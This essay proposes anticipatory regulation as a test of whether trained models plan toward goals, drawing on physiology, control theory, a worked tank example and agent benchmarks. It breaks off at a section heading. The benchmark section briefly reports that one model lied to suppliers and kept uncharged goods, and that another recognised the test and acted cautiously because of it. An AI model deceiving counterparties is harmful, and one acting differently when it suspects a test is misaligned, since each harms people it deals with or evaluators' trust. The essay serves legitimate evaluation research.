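# Anticipatory regulation as a test for goal-directedness in trained models

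## Reactive control, anticipation and goal pursuit

Anticipatory regulation is the adjustment of a system before a disturbance, so that the disturbance does less harm. Animals do it constantly, and engineers build it into machines. Physiologists, whose best-known name for it is now allostasis, contrast it with regulation that corrects an error after it occurs. The same contrast bears on whether a trained AI system pursues goals, in the sense of choosing actions for what it predicts they will bring about. Preparing for a disturbance seems to require a forecast, while correcting an existing error does not. Anticipatory regulation is therefore possible evidence that a system has a forecast and a goal, but it needs careful interpretation because bodies prepare for the future in several ways, some of which involve no foresight.

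### Correcting an error and acting before it

The standard example of correction is a room thermostat. A user sets the dial to 20 degrees, a sensor measures the air temperature, and a switch runs the heating whenever the reading falls below the dial setting. Temperature is the regulated variable, the quantity that the system keeps near a particular value, and that value, 20 degrees, is the set-point. An open window is a disturbance, an outside event that pushes the temperature away from the set-point. The error is the gap between the reading and the set-point. The heat changes the temperature that the sensor measures, so cause and effect form a loop. Engineers call this loop negative feedback because the heat counteracts the error.

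Physiologists borrowed it for the body. Harold Hammel, who worked on temperature regulation, wrote it in 1965 as a law, which Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, reproduce:

R − R₀ = α(T_h − T_set)

R₀ is the body's basal metabolic rate, R is its current rate, T_h is the measured body temperature, and T_set is the set-point. The constant α fixes how strongly the body responds. For heat production, α must be negative, since a colder body must burn more. When T_h equals T_set, the right-hand side is zero and the body does nothing extra, so it responds only after its temperature has moved away from the set-point. The response shrinks as the error shrinks, and the formula includes no prediction of what will happen next.

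Feedforward control acts on information about a disturbance or something that precedes it. A sprinter's heart rate and blood pressure climb on the starting blocks, before the legs have used any extra oxygen. A feedback loop that held blood pressure at its resting value would register this rise as an error and push the pressure back down. The rise makes sense only as preparation for the blood flow that the muscles will need a few seconds later. If the forecast is wrong, however, feedforward alone does not correct the mistake. Working regulators usually combine the two, with feedforward offsetting most of a disturbance and feedback correcting the rest.

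### From homeostasis to allostasis

Walter Cannon, an American physiologist, coined the word homeostasis in 1926 for the stability of the body's internal state. He chose the Greek root for "similar" rather than "same", and wrote more about ranges than fixed values. In his only diagram of the idea, blood glucose moves freely between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Above that range, the tissues, the liver and the muscles take up sugar, and below it, stores release sugar. Serious symptoms begin only at around 45. These responses all come after glucose has changed. According to *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2014), Cannon never discussed whether an organism might learn to anticipate a likely disturbance, although he knew of Pavlov's work on digestive secretions that start before food arrives.

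Prediction entered the subject through work on anti-aircraft guns. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to calculate where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, as *The Birth of Cybernetics* relates, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between a present state and an intended one. This led to a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

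*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sorts behaviour by a series of divisions. Active behaviour, for which the object supplies its own energy, is either random or purposeful, and "purposeful" means that an observer may interpret it as directed at some final condition. Some purposeful behaviour uses no feedback from its target, such as a snake's strike, which is too quick to be corrected. The rest uses feedback and is either predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba following a source is non-predictive because it responds only to where the source is now, while a cat chasing a mouse is predictive because it runs to where the mouse is going to be.

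Rosenblueth and colleagues sorted predictive behaviour into orders by the number of paths that must be foreseen. A cat chasing a mouse has to foresee one path, the mouse's. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two, the target's and the stone's. This step is more important than they made it. The mouse would follow some path even without the cat, but the stone has no path until somebody throws it, so foreseeing its path means foreseeing the effect of one's own action, which planning depends on. Their ranking did not distinguish paths that the animal's own action creates from other paths. They also deliberately ignored the object's internal organisation and studied only how its output relates to its input. They would therefore put a thrower who foresees the stone's flight in the same class as one whose arm has learned from long practice how far ahead to aim.

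Physiologists took up prediction later. In 1986 Martin Moore-Ede, a specialist in circadian rhythms (the body's daily cycles), distinguished reactive homeostasis from predictive homeostasis, in which responses begin before "a predictably timed challenge". Some responses require the body to make new proteins, which takes time, so a body that started only when the challenge arrived would respond too late. In *Allostasis* (1988), the neurobiologist Peter Sterling and the epidemiologist Joseph Eyer proposed the word "allostasis" instead, and described the principle of regulation as stability through change. Ramsay and Woods identify three tenets in the proposal: the most efficient regulation is anticipatory and draws on experience; the level that the body defends can and should shift with circumstances; and a central command in the brain coordinates the responses.

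Body temperature illustrates the second tenet, since a shifted set-point and a failed regulator can produce the same reading. A person in a very hot room and a person with a fever may both have a temperature of 39°C. The person in the hot room sweats, which opposes the rise, while the person with the fever shivers, which promotes it. Ramsay and Woods describe a scheme by the physiologist Christopher Gordon that treats a temperature change as forced on the body if the body's responses oppose it, and as a shift in the defended level if they assist it.

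Sterling's later statements are more combative. The abstract of *Allostasis* (2012) opens by calling the premise of homeostasis "flawed" because regulation serves survival and reproduction, not constancy for its own sake. Sterling accepts that feedback is everywhere in the body, but argues that correcting errors is too wasteful to be the main method and that an animal does better to move to a warmer place before it cools. *Predictive regulation and human design* adds that prediction makes errors both rarer and smaller, whereas homeostasis responds only after they occur. Sterling's book *What Is Health?* draws the same contrast throughout, describing how the brain directs the mobilisation of supplies to prevent errors.

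### The dispute over allostasis

Several physiologists doubted that allostasis was a new concept. Roger Carpenter argued in 2004 that it was a loose cluster of ideas that had always belonged to homeostasis. Carpenter blamed teachers for presenting negative feedback as if it were the only kind of biological control, a "folk-belief" that eventually spread to higher education. Bechtel and Bich note that the control processes Carpenter counted as homeostasis already went well beyond the thermostat and included feedback from an efference copy, an internal duplicate of a command that the brain has sent to the muscles. In stress research, a poor definition of stress leads to poor questions about the brain circuits behind it, and Day (2005) rejected allostasis as an aid to defining stress in *Defining stress as a prelude to mapping its neurocircuitry: no help from allostasis*. Allostasis had appealed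 partly because it drew attention to the wear on the body from prolonged regulation, called allostatic load, but Day asked whether homeostasis did not already imply that wear.

On the other side, Sterling argued in 2004 that allostasis should replace homeostasis. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge did not go that far, but he argued the same year that a response that prevents a deviation cannot be homeostatic, because no deviation triggers it. Anyone who defines homeostasis this way needs another term for what the sprinter's heart does.

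Ramsay and Woods take a position between the camps. They want to keep both terms, but they classify learned anticipation as homeostasis because it starts the same corrective responses earlier. They look for what distinguishes allostasis in how separate regulatory loops work with or against one another. In *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, Burggren and Wang (2026) tabulate ten terms that physiologists have derived from homeostasis, and they likewise treat allostasis as an expansion of the older concept.

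The critics have the stronger case on the history. Moore-Ede had described predictive homeostasis before 1988, Hammel had written about adjustable set-points in the 1960s, and Cannon never tied homeostasis to a fixed value. The defenders can fairly reply that textbooks taught the narrow, fixed-value reading and that it misled people. For example, blood glucose dips just before a meal, and researchers who had negative feedback in mind took the dip to be the error that makes an animal eat. But the dip may equally prepare the body for the meal by reducing the surge that follows. The two readings fit the same data but reverse the direction of cause. Neither camp denies that bodies anticipate. They disagree mostly about what each term should cover, and a test for goal pursuit can leave that open.

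Ramsay and Woods also question whether the body contains set-points at all, which is harder to leave open. Evelyn Satinoff argued in 1978 that no single controller runs body temperature. She cited other researchers' experiments in which heating either the spinal cord or the hypothalamus while cooling the other set off opposite responses at once. Many physiologists now picture several separate loops, each with its own threshold, whose combined effects produce a fairly steady temperature, called a balance point. Armadillos show how much this can differ from a thermostat. At 5 degrees below zero, they shivered until their rectal temperature was as much as 3 degrees above its level in comfortable surroundings, and in a later experiment the excess lasted through three hours of cold. An error-driven loop should have stopped the shivering as soon as the core was warm. Ramsay and Woods suggest that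 sensors near the skin kept driving it, and that the temperature settled where the competing influences balanced.

A steady value shows that influences balance there, but not necessarily that anything in the system stores the value or compares a reading with it. According to Bich and Menatti (2025) in *Homeostasis and Health*, the habit of looking for a feedback mechanism with a set-point wherever something stays constant comes from cybernetics, the study of control that Wiener founded. In physiology, "set-point" often means only that a system behaves as if it had one. A trained network that holds a quantity steady may also have no set-point inside it.

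### Four kinds of regulator

For testing, classifying systems by what their actions depend on is more useful than classifying them as homeostatic or allostatic, and four kinds are enough.

| Regulator | What its action depends on | An example from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive controller | The present error, and nothing else | Breathing quickens when sensors register a fall in blood oxygen |
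| Scheduled anticipator | A clock or a built-in rule that triggers action ahead of the disturbance | A daily clock readies the liver before meals |
| Cue-driven anticipator | A signal after which the system has learned to act, with no representation of what the action brings about | A familiar sign of food sets off insulin before the sugar arrives |
| Planner | Predicted consequences of the possible actions, compared with what the system currently aims at | A hiker drinks at the last spring, having worked out that the next stretch is dry |

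These are pure types, and real animals mix them. A person who plans ahead for water also shivers by reflex. Some cases are close to the border between types. For example, when cold air touches the skin, blood vessels constrict before the core has cooled at all. The cold skin is a kind of signal, but the link between the signal and the response is inherited, so this case belongs with the built-in rules. An equivalent term for "planner" in the literature is "model-based goal pursuer", which names the two things such a system must have, a model and a goal.

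The hardest distinction to draw is between a cue-driven anticipator and a planner. Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) write in *Embodied cognition and circular causality* that cognition involves anticipating both the need for an action and its outcome. A cue-driven anticipator anticipates at most the need. It starts acting at the right moment because the signal has come before trouble in the past, and it would start in the same way if the action had recently stopped working.

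The animal in *Allostasis* that moves to a warmer place before it cools might do so for any of three reasons. An internal clock might have reached the hour at which its species moves. A certain wind might have preceded cold so often that the wind now sets the animal walking. Or the animal might be currently seeking warmth and predict that it will cool if it stays but keep its heat under the rock. An observer measuring time and temperature would record the same walk in all three cases, and all three are allostasis. The term's advocates use it that broadly. Bechtel and Bich report that Sterling and a co-author, Jay Schulkin, count both the inherited circadian clock and learned preparation as ways of anticipating change. In Sterling's account, the first means of predictive regulation was a clock. The next was a form of learning in which a pulse of dopamine leads the brain to repeat whatever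 turned out better than expected. An animal can learn to repeat an action this way without knowing what the action does.

Anticipation therefore rules out a purely reactive controller but leaves the other three candidates possible. Writers on allostasis do not always distinguish these three. Sacco (2026), in *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation*, describes allostasis as "model-based predictive control" and links it to active inference, the theory that the brain acts to make its own predictions come true. Yet Sacco grants that the two have not been proven formally identical, because nobody has fully specified the model, the prediction errors and the rest in allostatic terms. Until somebody does, calling a body that anticipates "model-based" is a hypothesis that needs evidence beyond the anticipation.

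### The form of a goal and the form of control

Whether a system's goal is to hold a value steady or to maximise one is independent of whether it pursues that goal by reacting or by planning. A second confusion arises because people associate set-points with thermostats, and planning with the ambitious pursuit of more food, territory or points. They may then wrongly assume that a system which merely keeps something steady must be a simple controller, and that real goal pursuit means maximising.

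A planner can pursue a set-point. For each available sequence of actions, it predicts the values of the regulated variable x, adds up the squared gaps between those values and the set-point s, and picks the sequence with the smallest total. The hiker at the spring does something like this, with the body's water as x. A system can also climb towards a maximum by reaction alone, without forecasting. Some bacteria keep swimming while the concentration of food around them rises and turn at random when it falls, which takes them towards the richest spot.

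A set-point goal can be written mathematically as a maximisation goal, because keeping x near s is the same as maximising −(x − s)². In practice, though, a system that has reached its set-point has nothing further to gain, while one that maximises an open-ended quantity always does. Sterling's version of allostasis changes both the goal and the method of control, and evidence for one change is not evidence for the other. It replaces constancy with survival and reproduction as the purpose of regulation, and it replaces correction with prediction as the method.

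Goals to keep something in a given state are easier to test because the experimenter knows what counts as an error and in which direction a disturbance pushes, and can measure how early the system begins to compensate.

### What the test has to decide about a trained model

A trained model is a mathematical function, today usually a neural network, with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers in small steps to improve a score. When the model's job is to act, its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. A thermostat's policy fits on one line, while a trained network's policy is not written by a person and is spread across thousands to billions of numbers.

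It is harder to tell what kind of regulator a trained model is than it is for an ordinary machine. The maker of a thermostat can say what kind it is because they designed it. The physiologist Eugene Yates complained in 1996 that engineering models prove little about bodies for this reason, as the intention they show is the designer's. The developers of a trained network choose the task and the score, but training produces the mechanism. If a habit of opening a valve three steps after a light comes on earns the same score as planning, the score does not favour planning. The example used throughout is a network that learns to fill a tank before an expected draw of water. This network could be a scheduled anticipator, a cue-driven anticipator or a planner.

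Some would say that all of these systems pursue goals. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues required only feedback from the goal, so even a thermostat met their standard. They excluded the clock because it runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition. Ten years later, the philosopher Hans Jonas objected that a feedback device takes its goal from the larger system it serves. The test checks only whether the policy acts early because it predicts the effects of its actions and compares them with its goal, so it doesn't require settling what "purpose" means.

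Showing that a network plans requires two findings. The network must contain a world model, meaning information that could be used to predict how the world changes under each action. It must also use that information to choose its actions, since a network could accurately forecast the water level and still open the valve by reflex. The difference matters in practice when circumstances change. A reflex continues to produce the action that used to work, while a planner that learns of the change finds another way to reach its goal. Its developers may never have considered that route, so tests under the old conditions are a poor guide to its behavior under new ones.

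Preliminary searches found no standard protocol for a test of this name. The test draws on several fields. Physiology provides the distinction between correction and anticipation, and control theory provides ways to calculate what each kind of regulator would do. Researchers in animal learning have long distinguished habits from actions chosen for their results, and machine learning offers ways to examine the inside of a network. Each field designed its methods for its own purposes, so whoever runs the test must also show that a method that works on a rat or a heating system measures the same thing in a neural network.

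## Setting up a task in which anticipation can be seen

An observer can't say that a system prepared for a disturbance without knowing what it was protecting. Opening a valve early counts as preparation only if it keeps some quantity closer to its usual value. In a trained network, that quantity may not be the one the developers intended. They may have trained it to hold a water level steady, when it actually holds the reading of one sensor steady, or the pressure at the bottom of the tank. So the experimenter first finds the regulated variable, then builds a task in which preparation helps keep that variable near its usual value, and only then decides what to measure.

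### Finding the regulated variable

William T. Powers and his colleagues began developing perceptual control theory in the 1950s. According to the theory, organisms act to keep what they perceive near internal reference values. Its main experimental method is the test for the controlled variable, the theory's term for a regulated variable. Marken (2009) sets out the steps in *You Say You Had a Revolution*. The experimenter guesses at a variable, applies a disturbance that would change it if nothing resisted, and measures how much it changes. If it changes as much as it would without resistance, the guess was wrong. If it hardly changes, the experimenter tries other disturbances and provisionally accepts the guess if none of them has much effect.

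Marken gives the example of a beaver that might build its dam to silence the sound of running water. To test this, someone plays the sound through a loudspeaker near the beaver. If the noise stays loud, the beaver is not controlling it. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, it may be controlling the noise. Nobody had run the full test on beavers when Marken wrote, but field observations suggested that noise is one of the things they control.

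Unlike in most experiments, the experimenter is looking for the absence of an effect. A response alone would not identify the controlled variable. If someone places a heater beside a thermostat's sensor, the furnace produces less heat, but Marken points out that a device controlling humidity could show the same relationship. The size of a response can also mislead. A cyclist has to squeeze the brakes differently on a wet road, and an observer who recorded only the squeezing might wrongly conclude that the cyclist had changed. Similarly, a network will hold its valve open for longer if its inlet pipe has narrowed, even though the network itself has not changed.

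For a water tank, the test could begin by adding 3 extra units of water without warning. If nothing is done, the tank stays 3 units too full. A network that regulates the level and can drain up to 2 units per step will remove 2 and then 1. The experimenter then separates variables that normally move together. Lowering a solid block into the tank raises the level without changing the volume of water, so a network that responds by draining water is regulating the level, not the volume. In a simulation, the experimenter can also add 1 unit to the sensor's reading. If the true level then settles 1 unit too low, the network is regulating the reading.

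A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push without regulating anything, and an overflow pipe could likewise restore the level. The experimenter should therefore repeat the disturbance with the valve disconnected to see whether the level still recovers. Disturbances should also come without warning and well away from any cue, because a system that is preparing for something will let the level leave its set-point for a while and could look as if it did not regulate the level at all.

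Passing the test shows only that the system corrects deviations. It might still have no stored set-point, as may be true of the shivering armadillos, and it might not make forecasts.

### Three conditions that give anticipation a use

*DEMO1* (Powers, 1990) describes a computer exercise in which a person moves a handle to keep a cursor between two marks while the program pushes the cursor up and down with a disturbance that never appears on the screen. The handle's position has almost no correlation with the cursor's (0.2 or less), but its correlation with the disturbance is about −0.95, so the hand nearly mirrors something the person cannot see. This looks like foresight but need not be, because the disturbance changes slowly, as Powers notes, and somebody who cancels each small drift as it appears will do very well. Forecasting adds almost nothing in such a task, so an experimenter could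 not detect it from the score.

Anticipation is useful when a task delays or limits the system's action, includes a disturbance the system can forecast, and penalizes deviation.

Without the delay or limit, the system can cancel a disturbance as soon as it appears. The delay may come between the action and its effect, as when a body has to make new proteins before it can respond. A limit also slows correction, because a small valve needs several steps to replace what a large draw removes in one.

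A system can forecast a draw only if draws follow a regular schedule or a cue comes early enough for the system to act on it. If draws came at random, the system could do no better than to keep a permanent reserve, as shops do with safety stock. Because such a reserve is always there, it gives no evidence that the system expected any particular draw.

The task has to penalize deviations in both directions. If a tank's level could range freely between 14 and 26 units, as blood glucose can within Cannon's limits, preparing for a fall from 20 to 14 would be wasted effort. If the task penalized only low levels, the system could fill the tank at the first opportunity and would never need to time its action. Squaring the deviation avoids both problems and penalizes one large error more than several small ones. *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (2022) measures performance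 this way, using the mean squared error of a simulated agent that has to regulate both its temperature and its water.

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* recommends the same kind of cost as a safety measure. An agent with several needs would score roughly

−Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the present value of need i, sᵢ its set-point and wᵢ its importance. According to the essay, such an agent is content to stay idle once it has met all its current objectives. That holds for an agent that counts only present deviations. An agent that adds up future deviations as well has a reason to act while everything is still in order, if it expects trouble, and that early action is what the experimenter hopes to see.

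An agent can perform well in a changing world without anticipating the changes. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, simulated groups of six artificial animals in worlds where the food supply was constant, rose and fell gradually, or jumped between four items and one every 2,000 steps. Some animals had a fixed energy set-point, while others had a signal modelled on the hormone cortisol that lowered the set-point as the signal rose. The animals with movable set-points stayed viable for longer overall, and Khan describes the adjustment as anticipatory. Yet the signal depends on the animal's present errors, the food and companions it can currently see, and recent aggression. It does not forecast the next shortage, even in the world where shortages came on a regular cycle. Survival time could not have revealed this, so the experiment would have needed a measure such as when the set-point moved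 relative to when the food disappeared.

### The tank example

The tank starts at its set-point of 20 units, and a run lasts seven steps. At each step the network reads the level left by the previous step and sets a valve, which can add or drain up to 2 units. The flow through the valve and any draw then take effect together. A cue light comes on at step 1, and a draw removes 6 units at step 4. The penalty for the run is the sum of (level − 20)² over the seven steps.

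The reactive controller adds whatever is missing, up to the limit of 2, so it does nothing until it reads a level of 14 at the start of step 5. The best possible policy starts adding two steps sooner.

| Step | Event | Reactive: valve | Reactive: level | Reactive: cost | Best: valve | Best: level | Best: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cue | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
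| 3 | | 0 | 20 | 0 | +2 | 22 | 4 |
| 4 | Draw of 6 | 0 | 14 | 36 | +2 | 18 | 4 |
| 5 | | +2 | 16 | 16 | +2 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | | +2 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | | +2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | +6 | | 56 | +6 | | 8 |

Both runs add 6 units of water through three full openings of the valve. They differ only in timing, and making the same openings two steps earlier reduces the cost by six-sevenths.

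A short calculation shows why 8 is the minimum. Let a be the surplus above 20 at the end of step 3. With the valve fully open during the draw, the tank ends step 4 at a − 4 relative to the set-point. If a is below 2, the tank is still short by 2 − a after step 5. If a is above 2, the network must have begun filling at step 2, because the valve adds only 2 units a step, and the tank was then already over by a − 2. Either way the total is

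a² + (a − 4)² + (a − 2)² = 8 + 3(a − 2)²

which is smallest at a = 2. With no surplus at all, a = 0, the cost is 20. So a network that merely opens the valve during the draw, without waiting to read the error, already gets from 56 down to 20. Filling the tank beforehand saves the last 12.

Step 4 is the most revealing step in the best run, because the tank is at 22, above its set-point, and the network still adds water. A reactive controller reading 22 would drain 2 units, and the draw would then take the tank down to 14. The total cost would be 60, higher than if the tank had not been filled early. To prepare properly, a system has to stop its own error correction from undoing the preparation. One way to do this is Sterling and Eyer's idea of a shifting set-point. A reactive controller whose set-point is raised to 24 for steps 3 and 4, then returned to 20, produces exactly the best run.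 The record of levels is therefore compatible with a simple feedback loop plus something that changes its set-point, and the record alone does not show whether that something predicts anything.

### What to measure

The total cost measures how well a system performed but not how it achieved that result, so an experimenter studying anticipation also needs to record when the system acted.

The clearest sign of anticipation is action while the error is still zero. At step 3, the best policy adds 2 units although the reading is exactly 20, while the reactive controller adds none. But trained networks are rarely completely inactive, and one that always leaves its valve slightly open would seem to act without an error in every run. The experimenter should compare each run with a matched run that has no cue, and count only the difference as anticipation.

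Lead time is the number of steps from the first compensating action to the disturbance. It is 1 for the best policy, which starts at step 3, and −1 for the reactive controller, which starts at step 5. A longer lead can be worse. A network that filled the tank to 22 as soon as the light came on, and held it there until the draw, would have a lead of 3 and a cost of 16, twice the minimum. If the valve could add 6 units in one step, the ideal lead would be 0, because the network could match the draw exactly as it happened. Testers therefore have to work out the best lead for each task before calling a system slow or far-sighted.

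The system causes an error before the disturbance arrives by preparing for it. In the best run, this early deviation is 2 units at step 3. A correctly working reactive controller never causes such an error, so accepting a small early error to reduce the total error is good evidence against a reactive controller, though a learned reflex could produce the same deviation.

The remaining measurements come from runs in which the cue or the draw occurs without the other. After a false cue, when the light comes on but no draw follows, the best policy for ordinary runs takes the tank to 22 and then 24 before feedback brings it back through 22 to 20. The squared deviations from 20 sum to 24, whereas the reactive controller keeps the tank at 20 and has a total of zero. After an uncued draw, a network that combines preparation with feedback lets the tank fall to 14 and then recovers like the reactive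 controller, for a total of 56. A network with preparation and no feedback would leave the tank at 14 for the last four steps, for a total of 144.

These figures also determine how reliable the light must be for preparing to be worthwhile. If a draw follows the light with probability p, the average penalty is 8p + 24(1 − p) for always preparing and 56p for never preparing. The two are equal at p = 1/3. A network that ignores a light that is right one time in five may therefore be behaving sensibly, and the experimenter should not count this as a failure to anticipate. For the same reason, the experimenter should keep false cues rare and switch off the network's training during the test, or the network may learn that the light is unreliable.

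Uncued runs also show whether a network is counting steps. In ordinary runs the light always comes at step 1 and the draw at step 4, so a network could ignore the light and count. If it opens the valve at step 3 in a run without a light, it was counting. But a false cue can't separate a cue-driven anticipator from a planner, because both will fill the tank. Distinguishing them requires changing the tank itself, for example by making the valve work differently.

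### Existing tasks for language-model agents

The tank task suits a small network trained for it. For language models acting as agents, the closest existing tasks involve keeping a business stocked. The best known of these come from Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses.

Andon Labs' newer benchmark, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is the least suitable. In it, models invent their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. In early December 2026, one of these businesses, a service for same-day funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. The delays and costs are real, but an experimenter cannot schedule a surge in demand or repeat a week with the warning left out, and the measurements require both.

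Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2* comes much closer. A model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year, paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, and moves delivered goods from storage to the machine. Deliveries can run late and suppliers can go out of business. Sales vary with the price, the weekday, the season and the weather, so a good manager could order ahead of a busy period. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

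The latest results come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short report by a Chinese technology outlet in mid-November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Two months earlier, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported averages over six runs of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, far more than any of these models made.

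These balances depend on too many other things to serve as scores for anticipation. Andon Labs attributes the best results to steady tool use throughout the year and to finding goods at low prices. Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. GPT-6 Sol did well partly by lying to suppliers and keeping goods they had never charged it for. A model could order in time for every busy weekend and still finish low because it overpaid, and the final balance would not show that its orders had been well timed.

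A model may also recognise the test, as Fable 5.2 did. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recalled from the published paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It also suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and placed only small orders. Such a model may stock up before a busy period because of what it has observed in the simulation or what it has read about it, and may fail to stock up because it is cautious about being tested. An experimenter would do better to use unpublished demand figures that change from run to run.

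The original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, February 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that went off course. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed, or fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's context window filling up, so a shortage of memory does not seem to explain them. The misread schedules matter most for anticipation, because a model that thinks its goods have already arrived cannot time an order well, even if it forecasts demand accurately.

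People make a similar mistake in the beer game, a classroom exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which four players run a supply chain from factory to shop. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive, and players pay for both surplus stock and unfilled orders. Many forget what is already on its way and order it again, which causes large swings in orders up the chain. The standard game has the delay and the cost, but customer demand jumps only once and without warning, so a player who reacts late has not failed to forecast anything. A version for testing anticipation would need to announce the change in advance in some runs and not in others.

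| Task | Delay or limit on action | Forecastable disturbance | Cost for deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Yes | Some, but outside the experimenter's control | Only through lost profit |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Yes, deliveries take time | Yes for weekdays and seasons | Only through lost profit |
| Vending-Bench (2025) | Yes, deliveries take time | Partly, since sales follow a fixed demand model | Only through lost profit |
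| Beer game, standard version | Yes, orders and shipments take weeks | No, demand jumps without warning | Yes, for surplus and for shortage |

The business benchmarks fall short in the column on cost. The task is to make as much money as possible, so there is no set-point, and the best stock level changes with prices and the date. Unsold goods count for nothing at the end of the year, so a model that looks ahead should let its stock run down. An observer who took stock as the regulated variable would mistake this for a failure of control.

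BioBlue, by Roland Pihlakas and colleagues, is a set of homeostasis tests for language models in which the goal is to keep a quantity near a target. Such a target provides the penalty that the vending machine task lacks. But a target alone doesn't add a delay or a predictable disturbance, and without either, a model that corrects each error as it appears can do as well as one that plans.

Combining the two may be the simplest way to get a usable test. Vending-Bench 2 already has late deliveries and an email inbox. An experimenter could replace the profit goal with an instruction to keep 100 cans in storage, and penalize the model each day by the squared difference between the stock and 100. Removing 30 cans without notice would show whether the model regulates the stock. An email could then announce a street fair on day 60. If deliveries take five days, an order placed after day 55 would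 arrive too late. The lead time is the number of days between the order and the fair, and the deviation caused by preparing is the surplus in storage before day 60. In some runs the fair would be cancelled without notice, and in others the crowd would arrive with no email beforehand.

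## Anticipation that needs no model of consequences

Even organisms without a brain prepare for changes before they happen, so early action in the tank or the storeroom rules out a reactive controller but little else. In several of these cases, biologists can say what the organism predicts, what stores the prediction and what would fool it.

### Bacteria that prepare for the gut

*Escherichia coli* lives in the intestines of mammals and also in soil, sediment and water. When a mammal swallows the bacterium, the temperature around it rises to 37°C at once, but the oxygen level falls later, as the bacterium moves down the gut. A cell that waited for the oxygen to fall before changing its metabolism would lose time. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) asked whether the cells use warmth as an advance signal of the drop in oxygen.

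They warmed cultures from 25 to 37 degrees while keeping them rich in oxygen, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. The cells reduced the activity of genes for oxygen-based respiration and increased the activity of genes that help them when oxygen is scarce. The response to warming resembled the response to losing oxygen, with a correlation of 0.39. Ultraviolet light and osmotic stress produced responses with correlations of only −0.06 and 0.11, so the cells were not just reacting to stress in general. The response is a mistake in an oxygen-rich flask, where the bacteria have been warmed without entering a gut.

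The link between the bacteria's responses to heat and low oxygen is probably an adaptation to an environment where oxygen usually falls after warming. If it came from shared biochemistry that no cell can avoid, selection could not have loosened it so quickly. Tagkopoulos and colleagues grew the bacteria in reversed conditions, where oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase increased by more than half. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation with the low-oxygen response was 0.53 in the original strain and only 0.19 in the evolved one.

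But a fall in oxygen also switched on genes that protect against heat, even though warmth normally comes first. Some of the apparent forecasting may therefore be the cell recognising, from either signal, that it is now inside an animal. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found a one-way link. In the gut, *E. coli* meets the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose does not switch on those for lactose.

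The doctoral thesis behind this work, Mitchell's *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), reports that cells that spent three hours with lactose before moving to maltose grew into a slightly larger population than cells without that exposure. Reversing the order of the sugars gave no advantage, and neither did starting with galactose or sucrose. Three strains grown on lactose for 500 generations without maltose had lost much of the early response that prepares cells for maltose, but they still grew normally on maltose.

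Lactose activates the maltose genes to only a little over a third of their full response. Mitchell built a mathematical model that weighs the burden of making proteins too early against the benefit of having them ready, and in that model a partial response works best for the delays found in the gut. The partial response acts as a hedge, but the cell doesn't calculate it; selection set its level over many generations. If a trained network prepares partially and by a sensible amount, that isn't a sign of deliberation either.

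This kind of anticipation can handle even a complicated condition. Tagkopoulos and colleagues also simulated cells whose internal chemistry changed by random mutation. In one simulated world, food became plentiful shortly after either of two signals appeared alone, but not after both appeared together. Selection eventually produced a chemical network that made the food-harvesting protein at the right time. Eleven of the network's 31 links were enough to produce this timing.

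Tagkopoulos and colleagues describe such networks as forming internal representations of their environment, and the wiring does carry information about which events tend to follow others. But a world model must also carry information about what would follow each available action, and the experimental results don't require the networks to have that. A single bacterium inherits its link and cannot revise it, so the link belongs with the built-in rules, although the bacterium's ancestors acquired it through something like learning. A trained network is in a similar position once its developers stop adjusting its weights.

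Selection does not always produce anticipation, either. Mitchell spent three months exposing bacteria to maltose followed by damaging heat, hoping they would evolve to prepare for the heat when the maltose arrived. Instead, they became more resistant to heat. Training may likewise produce a network that copes without anticipation, for example by keeping a permanent reserve.

### Thirst on a clock

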